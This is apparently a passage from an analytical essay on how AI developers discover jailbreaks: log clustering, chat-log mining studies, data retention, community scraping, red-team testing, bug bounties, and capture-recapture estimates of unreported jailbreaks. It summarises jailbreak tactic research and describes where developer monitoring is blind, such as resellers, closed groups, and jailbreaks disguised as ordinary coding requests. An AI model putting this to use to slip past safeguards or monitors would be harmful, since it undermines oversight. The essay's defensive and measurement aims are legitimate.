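
Grouping similar conversations helps developers find unreported jailbreaks. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic and the number of exchanges, then sorts similar conversations into clusters. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) compares it to the way Google tracks search trends. According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic has used the tool to find coordinated misuse that wouldn't be visible in a single conversation, and to look for unexpected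 problems when it releases new capabilities.

Grouping is best at finding the jailbreaks that a developer could most easily have found on Reddit. If 5,000 people paste the same prompt into Claude, their conversations will probably form a conspicuous cluster, but those of 20 people who share a prompt on a private server may not, especially if they use it for 20 different stories. The results published in *Clio* also exclude business customers and everyone who connects through an API key, as many role-players and criminal services do. Anthropic may watch that traffic in other ways.

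### What WildTeaming found in chat logs

The best public demonstration of how much chat logs can reveal is *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024), which is more than two years old. Jiang and colleagues searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations for jailbreak tactics that users had tried without being asked to.

The researchers started with conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the user's message or the answer. They sent the users' messages to a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these by hand and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labeled the tactics in all the messages, starting from those 35 and adding new ones. It found 105,438 uses of a tactic, about six per message, which the researchers merged into 5,688 distinct types.

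The same method found only 510 types in a well-known set of 666 jailbreak prompts. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary users are more inventive than the known collections suggest. The comparison is a little unfair, since they had 25 times as many messages from ordinary users but found only 11 times as many types. Still, the logs clearly contained many types that nobody had catalogued.

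A program that picked some of these tactics at random and had a language model apply them got GPT-4 to answer about 80% of 159 harmful requests. It was only slightly better than an existing automated method at finding one successful attack per request, but considerably better at finding several different ones. The researchers also used the tactics to build a large set of safety training examples, so a trick that a user tells nobody about may still end up in a developer's training data. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticizes the original program for ignoring which combinations had worked before, so researchers are still trying to improve on the idea.

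But the study could find only what the moderation tool had already flagged. It also left out conversations with more than one exchange, which excluded every long role-play. And because the small model was easy to fool, many of the messages might have failed against ChatGPT. The study shows that a developer can learn a great deal about users' general methods from its logs, but not that it would notice a particular working jailbreak.

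### When the developer doesn't keep the conversation

A developer can search only the conversations it keeps. For some business customers, it deletes each request and answer after processing them, an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI still ran automated checks on this traffic, but only on each interaction separately.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required these customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days if they wanted to use the new models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as those that try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small number of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags them, and a log records each access.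 The rule didn't affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Businesses with sensitive data objected. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the customer keeps control of the data or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also backing away from its requirement within two weeks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day rule as the default, but eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers store the monitoring data themselves.

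This is a reasonable compromise for a hospital or a bank, but the developer learns less from it. An alert about severe cybersecurity misuse may be enough for OpenAI to suspend an account, but it doesn't include what the user typed. Unless the customer shares the conversation, OpenAI's engineers can't reproduce the jailbreak or train a classifier on it. This probably matters little for hobbyists, who rarely use a bank's internal software.

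### Watching the communities

Developers can also read what jailbreakers write to each other. *PrompTrend* suggests what they would find. From January to May 2025, its researchers ran software that checked Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and some security forums every hour for posts containing any of 127 terms related to security flaws. A language model then judged whether each match was relevant, which left 352 candidates. After removing unreadable files and near-duplicates, the researchers had 198 jailbreaks: 85 from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums.

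The software collected 85 jailbreaks from Discord, 42.9% of its total. The researchers describe this as Discord's share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but their method can't show where a jailbreak first appeared. They took a single snapshot and didn't follow prompts from one site to another, so a jailbreak collected on Discord could have started on Reddit.

The collection probably also has large gaps. None of the final 198 came from X, although Pliny and many others post jailbreaks there. The researchers also write that their system narrowed 2.1 million posts a day to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 198 over five months.

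Most of these jailbreaks didn't work well. The researchers altered each one in 71 ways and tried the results on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. About 2% of all attempts succeeded, and 2.8% of those using jailbreaks from Discord. Some alterations may have broken prompts that would otherwise have worked, so the success rate for the originals could be higher.

None of the 198 jailbreaks scored above 47 out of 100 on the researchers' risk scale. The researchers suggest that people keep the most serious jailbreaks private, which is plausible, but the scores would look the same if serious jailbreaks were rare. The researchers' policy was to alert the affected companies within 48 hours to any jailbreak that scored 80 or more, so it didn't require them to report any of the 198. Developers can still read the dataset online.

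*PrompTrend* covered only public, English-language communities, so a developer that copied its method would find only jailbreaks that people had shared openly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how often it learns of a closed group's jailbreak from a leak or from someone in the group.

Public boasting can help a developer search its logs, even when the boaster withholds the prompt. Anthropic reviewed usage after Pliny's Fable 5 claim and found no successful attempt. There may not have been any, or the review may have missed the same conversations that the classifiers missed.

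### Testers and automated search

A developer doesn't need to see a group's jailbreak if its own testers find the same one. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the models for over a month.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks. This rate fell to zero after OpenAI added further defences.

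The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

A hobbyist would find GPT-5.6 harder to break than "within hours" suggests. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. But the private companies had similar help, and OpenAI blocked everything they found before launch. The institute's success therefore suggests that there are many universal jailbreaks and that each group of testers finds only some of them.

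OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar results for the next major release. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, while OpenAI's own searches found new ones that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI's testers had more access, including to the model's private reasoning, and they may have blocked some jailbreaks before the companies could find them.

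Testing by officials doesn't always end with a confirmed fix either. The institute's earlier jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

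Security researchers have tried to measure how often two people independently find the same software flaw. Governments care because an enemy may also find a flaw that they keep secret for spying. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits from a private stockpile in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year.

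Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure than RAND in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that 15% to 20% of them are found by at least two people within a year. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicates among reported flaws, while RAND studied flaws held by professionals who had kept them secret and may have chosen ones that were hard to find.

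If jailbreaks were rediscovered at the same rate as software flaws, rediscovery would pose little risk to a closed group. The chance of it happening within six months, a long time for a leading model to stay current, would be about 3% at RAND's rate and 11% at the top of the other range.

The rate is probably higher for jailbreaks. Far more people can look for them, because all they need is a chat window, whereas finding a serious flaw in a web browser usually takes much rarer skills. These people also start from the same few dozen public techniques, and developers can run automated searches continuously.

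It is hard to say when two people have found the same jailbreak, just as it is hard to identify duplicate reports to a bounty programme. Rediscovery almost never happens if only identical prompts count, but it happens every day if any use of role-play counts. For a closed group, the useful test is whether the developer's fix for a jailbreak found by its own testers would also block the group's version.

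OpenAI's recent results suggest that developers sometimes find unreported jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks automatically. It tested two models, without classifiers, on attacker-written prompts about high-risk biology that were designed to beat its older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, and Astra must have refused at least about 95% of those.

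A group's jailbreak may therefore stop working on the next model even though nobody at the developer ever saw it. But automated attackers may be more like each other than like an inventive person, so training against them might do less to stop human jailbreakers.

### What developers can't see

Open-weight models such as GPT-OSS are the clearest blind spot, because OpenAI has no logs or accounts to review. The company can still try to jailbreak its own copy, read the forums and wait for reports.

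Requests sent through a reseller or a stolen account still reach the developer's model, and its classifiers still check them, but the developer can't reliably tell who sent them. A reseller may mix hundreds of customers' requests in one account, and a thief's requests arrive under the name of a legitimate business. OpenAI lets companies that serve many people label each person's requests so that it can act against one user without punishing the rest, but a seller of jailbroken access has no good reason to do this.

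Developers concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, so a jailbreak for explicit fiction may attract little attention even if an automated system flags it. Role-players who worry that a developer is studying their prompts may be overestimating the developer's interest in them.

The hardest jailbreaks to find are those that look like ordinary use. Anthropic said in June that it relied on monitoring to detect and shut down any attack that got past Fable 5's other defences. But monitoring, like the classifiers, has to detect that something is wrong, and a successful jailbreak has already passed at least some of these checks. Failed attempts are easier to detect, so someone still searching for a jailbreak will usually be flagged at some point, while someone who receives a finished one may never be.

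Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 relied on a request to fix some code, which thousands of programmers make every day. Anthropic had the new 30-day storage rule in place, but a reviewer who opened a conversation like that would probably have taken it for a programmer repairing software.

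## What share of discovered jailbreaks reaches developers?

Anthropic knows about Amazon's jailbreak because Amazon reported it. Finding out how typical that is would require counting every discovered jailbreak, including those the developer never hears about. The developer's share is the fraction of discovered jailbreaks that the affected model's developer learns about by any route. Nobody seems to have measured it, though a few studies of reporting come close. Simple arithmetic can show which missing facts matter most.

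### What studies of reporting have found

The closest thing to a measured reporting rate comes from academic papers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out hacking attacks autonomously. Nine described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of those nine mentioned telling the model's developer.

The researchers may have made reports that they didn't mention, or used familiar tricks that weren't worth reporting, so zero out of nine may not be as bad as it looks. They also published their work, so a developer could have learned something by reading it.

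In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues concluded that AI flaw reporting "is not working at present" and built a form that can send one report to many organizations. They haven't yet tested whether the form leads people to report more.

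Some companies offer nowhere to report jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognized AI vulnerabilities. Companies that make models did better than those that build products on them, so the averages probably understate how well OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Surveys of people who look for ordinary software bugs cover withholding more directly. According to *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), from HackerOne, nearly two-thirds of hackers had found bugs and chosen not to report them. Their reasons included threatening legal language on the company's website (38%), no obvious channel for reporting (21%), and the company having ignored earlier reports (15%). *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) found that 19% had not reported a bug because nobody offered a bounty.

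These are shares of people, so they are weak evidence of the share of bugs that gets reported. A hacker who reported 99 bugs and withheld one counts the same as one who withheld all 100. HackerOne also sells reporting programmes and benefits if companies think they are missing something. Asking jailbreakers what they did with the last five jailbreaks they found could avoid the first problem. Such a survey would still miss many members of closed groups, who have little reason to answer.

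### A model of the developer's share

Without a measurement, the best starting point is to divide jailbreaks among the four choices. For each choice, multiply the fraction of jailbreaks that go that way (*f*) by the chance that the developer learns of them (*p*). The developer's share is the sum of the four results:

*S* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + *f*₄*p*₄

Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented:

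| Choice | Fraction of jailbreaks | Chance the developer learns | Contribution to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 40% | 0.95 | 38 points |
| Reported privately | 15% | 1.0 | 15 points |
| Kept in a closed group | 35% | 0.4 | 14 points |
| Sold | 10% | 0.3 | 3 points |
| Total | 100% | | 70% |

If someone reports a jailbreak and later publishes it, it counts only once, as a report. Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody can count as a closed group of one.

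The share of discovered jailbreaks that reaches developers depends heavily on how likely developers are to detect the ones closed groups use. If that chance is 10% instead of 40%, the share falls to 59.5%, and if it is 70%, the share rises to 80.5%. Whether developers notice 90% or 100% of published jailbreaks makes little difference by comparison.

### What a bounty adds

Suppose a new bounty persuades some people to report jailbreaks they would otherwise have published, and these make up 10% of all discovered jailbreaks. The share that reaches the developer rises only from 70% to 70.5%, because the company would have seen nearly all of those posts anyway. If the same number of reports came from closed groups instead, the share would rise to 76%.

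If a bounty attracts people who would have published their jailbreaks anyway, the company learns little that it wouldn't have learned for free. The bounty may still be worth the money because the company learns about the jailbreaks earlier.

Rewards probably attract publishers more easily than role-players, because publishers were going to give up their jailbreaks anyway, while role-players want to keep using theirs. A very large reward might persuade role-players, but OpenAI's largest is for biology, which few of them need help with.

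The model also assumes that developers notice every private report, which is optimistic for some companies, given the automated reply that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. If a company overlooks one report in five, persuading publishers to report privately lowers the share of jailbreaks it learns about by 1.5 points for every ten publishers who switch, because it would have noticed more of those jailbreaks on X.

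Bounties also lead people to look for jailbreaks they wouldn't have looked for otherwise. Suppose people discover 1,000 jailbreaks and the developer knows about 700. If a bounty then leads people to find and report another 200, the developer knows about 900 out of 1,200. The share it knows about has risen from 70% to 75%, but it still doesn't know about the same 300.

### Why a count of reports can mislead

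Discoverers probably handle severe jailbreaks differently. Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak after years of publishing nearly everything, closed groups have more reason to hide one that took weeks to find, and criminals will pay for one that helps with hacking. Suppose discoverers publish 10% of severe jailbreaks, report 20%, keep 45% in closed groups and sell 25%. The developer would then learn of 55%, if the chances of detection were the same as before.

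Even that may be too high, because someone with a severe jailbreak may use it more carefully. But developers watch the most dangerous subjects more closely, and a large biology bounty could bring in more reports than I assumed for jailbreaks overall.

A company that publishes only the number of reports it receives reveals very little about the share of discovered jailbreaks it learns of. In the first example, 1,000 discovered jailbreaks produce 150 private reports. If the company received 300 the next year, it could announce that reports had doubled. But it would learn of only seven or eight more jailbreaks if the extra 150 reports came from people who would otherwise have published, compared with 90 more if they came from closed groups.

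The count could rise while the developer learns about fewer severe jailbreaks. If ten severe jailbreaks were sold that year instead of being reported privately, the developer would learn about seven fewer of them, and a large increase in minor reports would hide the loss.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists often need to count animals they can't see, and their method might work for jailbreaks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it to security professionals with frogs. Catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. A week later, catch 62 and see how many have marks. If six do, then marked frogs make up about a tenth of the second catch, so the original 41 should be about a tenth of the pond. This method is called capture-recapture, and its basic formula is:

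*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *m* is the number of animals caught both times, and *N* is the estimated total. For the pond, *N* is about 424. Geer recommends a slightly different formula that corrects for small samples and gives 377.

For jailbreaks, the two catches could be a list of private reports and a list of public posts. Suppose a developer has 60 privately reported jailbreaks and finds 90 published ones, with 18 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 90 / 18, or 300. The developer knows of 60 + 90 − 18 = 132 jailbreaks, or 44% of the estimated total.

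Even if every assumption behind the method held, random sampling error would make this estimate rough. With the small-sample correction, the estimated total is about 291, with a standard 95% interval of about 197 to 386, so the developer's share could be anywhere from 34% to 67%.

### How disclosure rules distort the overlap

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a jailbreak more or less likely to be on the other. Bounty secrecy terms violate this assumption because they stop people from publishing what they report. Suppose such terms kept nine of the 18 shared jailbreaks off the public list. The developer would have 60 reports, 81 public posts and an overlap of nine, for an estimated total of 540. It would still know about the same 132 jailbreaks, but their share of the estimated total would fall to 24%.

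Discoverers who report a jailbreak and then publish it after a fix cause the opposite error. If another 18 reporters had done this, the public list would have 108 entries and the overlap would be 36. The estimated total would drop to 180, and the developer's estimated share would rise to 73%. So the same 132 known jailbreaks can produce estimates of 24%, 44% or 73%, depending on what reporters are allowed to publish and whether they do.

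Easy jailbreaks also inflate the overlap because many people find them, and some report them while others post them. Geer repeats a suggestion from earlier software design research to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. But each group must include some flaws that more than one person has found, and there may be too few severe jailbreaks for that.

The formula also requires the total to stay the same between the two catches. Jailbreaks stop working and new models arrive every few months, so both lists should cover one model over a short period. But a short period leaves little time for the lists to overlap. In RAND's study of secret software flaws, outsiders had found only 0.87% of a stockpile after 90 days, according to CyberScoop. Jailbreak lists probably overlap more than that, but a developer whose lists shared only one or two jailbreaks would learn almost nothing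 from the formula.

### Jailbreaks that can't appear on either list

The formula can't count jailbreaks held by a closed group that never reports or publishes anything, however carefully someone compiles the lists. If 200 such jailbreaks existed in addition to the estimated 300, and the developer had detected none of them, the developer's true share would be 26% instead of 44%.

Geer noted that the most skilled finders of software flaws "are not talking". Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* reports that RAND attributed the low rate of rediscovery partly to private hunters seeking different flaws from people who intend to publish. Closed groups may similarly want a jailbreak that lasts through a long story, which would earn little attention on X and no bounty.

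Adding another list can help only if it is a different kind of list. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on the actions of AI agents while a separate program kept the true count. In a live test, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs when it used two activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed, but in only ten when it used the two logs alone.

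Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the record of changes couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before. A developer whose lists all miss the same closed groups could likewise get a precise but wrong answer.

It is also unclear what the total includes. If the overlap comes from different people finding the same jailbreak, the estimate includes jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, while the developer's share covers only those that someone has found. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that undiscovered software flaws are effectively unlimited. If the same is true of jailbreaks, the estimated total will keep growing as people search harder.

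Aggarwal and Singh illustrate this in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* with a related method that compares two equal searches, each of which removes the flaws it finds. If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, the estimated total is 80² / (80 − 60), or 320. In their invented example of a more powerful AI search, the two searches find 800 and 720, and the estimate rises to 8,000. Better tools could similarly make the share of discovered jailbreaks that reaches a developer appear to fall sharply in a year when nobody had become more secretive.

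### When two prompts are the same jailbreak

All of these calculations require deciding which prompts count as one jailbreak. *PrompTrend* cut 312 readable entries to 198 by merging those that scored above 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A different cutoff would have produced a different number. The 2023 study *Do Anything Now* could have reported either 1,405 jailbreaks or 131 clusters of similar ones.

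A very strict matching rule makes the estimated total too large. Biologists have the same problem when identifying animals from genetic samples, because an error in reading the DNA creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, ghosts add to the number of marked animals but not to the overlap, so the population looks bigger than it is. A reworded jailbreak can inflate the total in the same way if it is counted as new. If the developer in the earlier example recognized only six of its 18 matches, it would estimate a total of 900 and a share of 16%.

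A loose rule has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer counted techniques instead of prompts, and found 20 techniques in its 60 reports and 25 in the 90 posts, with 15 appearing in both. The estimated total would be about 33 techniques, and the developer would know 30 of them, or 90%. Both results could be correct, because a developer can know nearly every technique and still have seen few of the prompts that use them.

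As with rediscovery, the most useful test of whether two prompts are the same jailbreak is probably whether one fix stops both. This would also keep hundreds of generated combinations of public techniques from adding hundreds of jailbreaks to the total. But the count would depend on the fix. A company that blocked all biology questions would count every biology jailbreak as one, while a company that blocked only exact wording would count thousands. Comparing companies would require a shared set of test fixes, or at least shared rules.

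### What developers and bounty firms could publish

For a usable estimate, developers would have to report how many distinct jailbreaks of each model they learned about in a given period, how severe these were, and how they first heard of each one. They would also need to record whether each reported jailbreak was already public. Longpre and colleagues found that only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center include a question about this, so most organizations don't routinely collect the data on overlap that capture-recapture requires.

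Bounty firms could also publish the number of duplicate reports. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) describes a method that needs only one list. The number of flaws that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters, is on average slightly more than the chance that the next encounter involves an unseen flaw. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29% and the true figure was 28%. If a bounty firm received 200 reports and 50 described a jailbreak that nobody else had reported, the next report would have about a 25% chance of describing a jailbreak new to the firm.

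This works only if people keep sending duplicates, and a programme that pays only the first reporter discourages duplicates. It also covers only the kind of people who send reports. Still, a firm that already has the data could publish the figure without revealing any prompts.

An independent organization could match reports with public posts and with other companies' lists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks, pass them to every affected developer and publish statistics on frequency, severity and time to fix. The clearinghouse could easily also publish how much the lists overlap and whether each reporter had signed a secrecy agreement.

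Closed groups would still be the largest gap. When a private server's archive leaks, though, a developer could check how many of the working jailbreaks in it the developer had recorded before the leak. If it had recorded eight out of 40, the chance of detection for that group was 0.2. Using that figure for all closed groups in the first model would lower the developer's share from 70% to 63%. Large, careless groups are more likely to leak and also easier to detect, so the true chance across all closed groups would probably be lower than 0.2.

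Developers may not want to collect these figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting risks because the records could help people sue them for negligence. To calculate what share of discovered jailbreaks reaches it, a company would have to estimate how many working jailbreaks it doesn't know about, and a plaintiff could use that estimate as evidence.
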